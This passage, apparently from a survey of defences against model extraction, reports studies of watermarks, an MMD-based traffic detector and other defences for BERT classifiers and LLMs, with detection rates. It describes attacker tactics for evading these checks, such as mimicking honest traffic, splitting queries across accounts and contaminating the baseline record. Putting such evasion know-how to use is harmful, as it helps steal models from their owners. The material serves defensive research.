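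A watermark also has to survive attempts to remove it. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, removed most of the signal from several older watermarks in image classifiers, then proposed one that is harder to remove. The owner trains the victim to put a varied set of unrelated inputs into an extra class. On a text classifier that used BERT embeddings, this lowered the victim's accuracy from 98.2% to 98.0%. Copies put 94% to 97% of the marked texts into the classes the owner checks, compared with 15% for a model without the watermark. After an attempt to remove the watermark, copies still put 81% to 89% of the marked texts into those classes.

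### Watching traffic instead of single queries

An extraction attack usually involves thousands of queries, so a pattern may be visible in the traffic even if each query looks harmless. In June 2026, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, described a detector that compares 1,500 incoming queries at a time with a sample of past honest traffic. A public sentence encoder turns each query into a vector, and a kernel function gives each pair of vectors a similarity between 0 and 1. The detector then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

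MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within the honest sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If both sets of queries come from the same source, the result is close to zero. The owner compares honest samples with each other and sets the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the results, so the method needs no examples of attacks. This threshold should give about 5% false alarms, but the actual rate was 0.3%, probably because the detector averages each window's score over 20 honest samples, which makes the score less variable. With only one sample, the rate was 5.3%.

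The detector analyzes only the queries, so it can protect a classifier just as well as the large language models mentioned in the paper's title. Eight of the 14 tests used RANDOM and WIKI queries for the four BERT tasks. The detector caught every window in which at least a quarter of the queries were attack queries. The table shows the share of windows it caught when the proportion was lower.

| Queries | Attacker sends 5% of the window | Attacker sends 10% of the window |
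|---|---|---|
| SST-2, RANDOM | 88.0% | 100% |
| SST-2, WIKI | 52.7% | 100% |
| MNLI, RANDOM | 65.3% | 100% |
| MNLI, WIKI | 11.3% | 100% |
| SQuAD, RANDOM | 86.0% | 100% |
| SQuAD, WIKI | 4.0% | 60.7% |
| BoolQ, RANDOM | 90.7% | 100% |
| BoolQ, WIKI | 4.0% | 51.3% |

WIKI queries are harder to detect than RANDOM ones on every task, and they make better copies. Even so, a detection rate of 4% could be useful over a long attack. If attack queries made up 5% of the traffic, a 1x attack on SQuAD would spread over about 1,170 windows and set off about 47 alarms. The owner would have to distinguish these from false alarms, and the tests don't measure the false alarm rate precisely. None of the 150 honest SQuAD windows set off an alarm, but the true rate could still be up to about 2%, or about 23 false alarms over 1,170 windows.

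A short attack gives the owner far fewer chances to detect it. Copying a frozen BERT-base classifier takes 769 ordinary-looking queries, which would fill only about ten windows if they made up 5% of the traffic. Anything that reduces the number of queries an attacker needs, including a good public base model, therefore also makes the attack harder to notice.

Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who chose SST-2 queries that resembled honest traffic. Detection at 5% fell from 84% to 70%, but the copy's accuracy fell too, from 76.4% to 67.4%. They tried only two simple versions of this attack, and a better one might lose less accuracy.

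The honest traffic in these tests was probably too uniform. For SST-2, it consisted only of sentences from that dataset, whereas a real sentiment service would receive many kinds of text. The detector also needs a clean record of past traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of that record, the detector raised false alarms on 62.7% of honest windows.

### Defences tested on text generators

In October 2026, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* compared ten defences under the same conditions. One of the ten was the traffic detector, whose paper shares two authors with this one. All the models were text generators, not classifiers. In the defence tests, the victim was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the copies started from Qwen2.5-7B, and each attack used 1,000 queries.

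Three of the defences, MMD, SEAT and PRADA, inspect queries, here in batches of 50. MMD caught all 20 batches from QEDKS, an attack that generates its own questions from templates and follow-ups. It caught none of the 20 from SeqKD, which uses a fixed pool of prompts, mostly from real chatbot users. SEAT caught all 20 from QEDKS and one from SeqKD. PRADA, originally designed for image classifiers, caught none from QEDKS and one from SeqKD. It also flagged one of the four honest batches, though four are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. These detectors look for unusual questions, so they can miss an attacker who copies a chat model using ordinary ones.

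Three other defences alter the victim's replies to make them less useful for training a copy. Across nine combinations of defence and attack, the largest drop in the copy's accuracy was 3.5 points, from 63.3% to 59.8%, and two copies became slightly more accurate.

The three watermarks in the benchmark did not reliably show up in the copies. One of them gave strong evidence of copying (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸) against a copy whose training data had never contained the watermark. The tenth defence checks whether a suspect model gives the same answers as the victim to 508 multiple-choice questions. Two of the three copies agreed with the victim less often than any of the four models that were not copies.

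These results are consistent with the successful watermarking of BERT classifiers, because the copies in those experiments were trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of replies, often in many passes, while the copies in the benchmark were trained on 1,000. Zhao and colleagues had already warned that their watermark may fail when the attacker makes few queries.

Attackers can also divide their queries among many accounts and resellers so that no single account looks suspicious, as *Watermark Basins* (2026) points out. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for this case that leaves single-account users unaffected. It coordinates a text generator's random choices across accounts, so that different accounts asking similar questions tend to get matching replies, while each account still sees the normal variety. In the simplest version, if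 K accounts each send T queries, they get only T different replies in total, instead of K × T. This can't protect a BERT classifier, which makes no random choices and gives every account the same probabilities for the same text.
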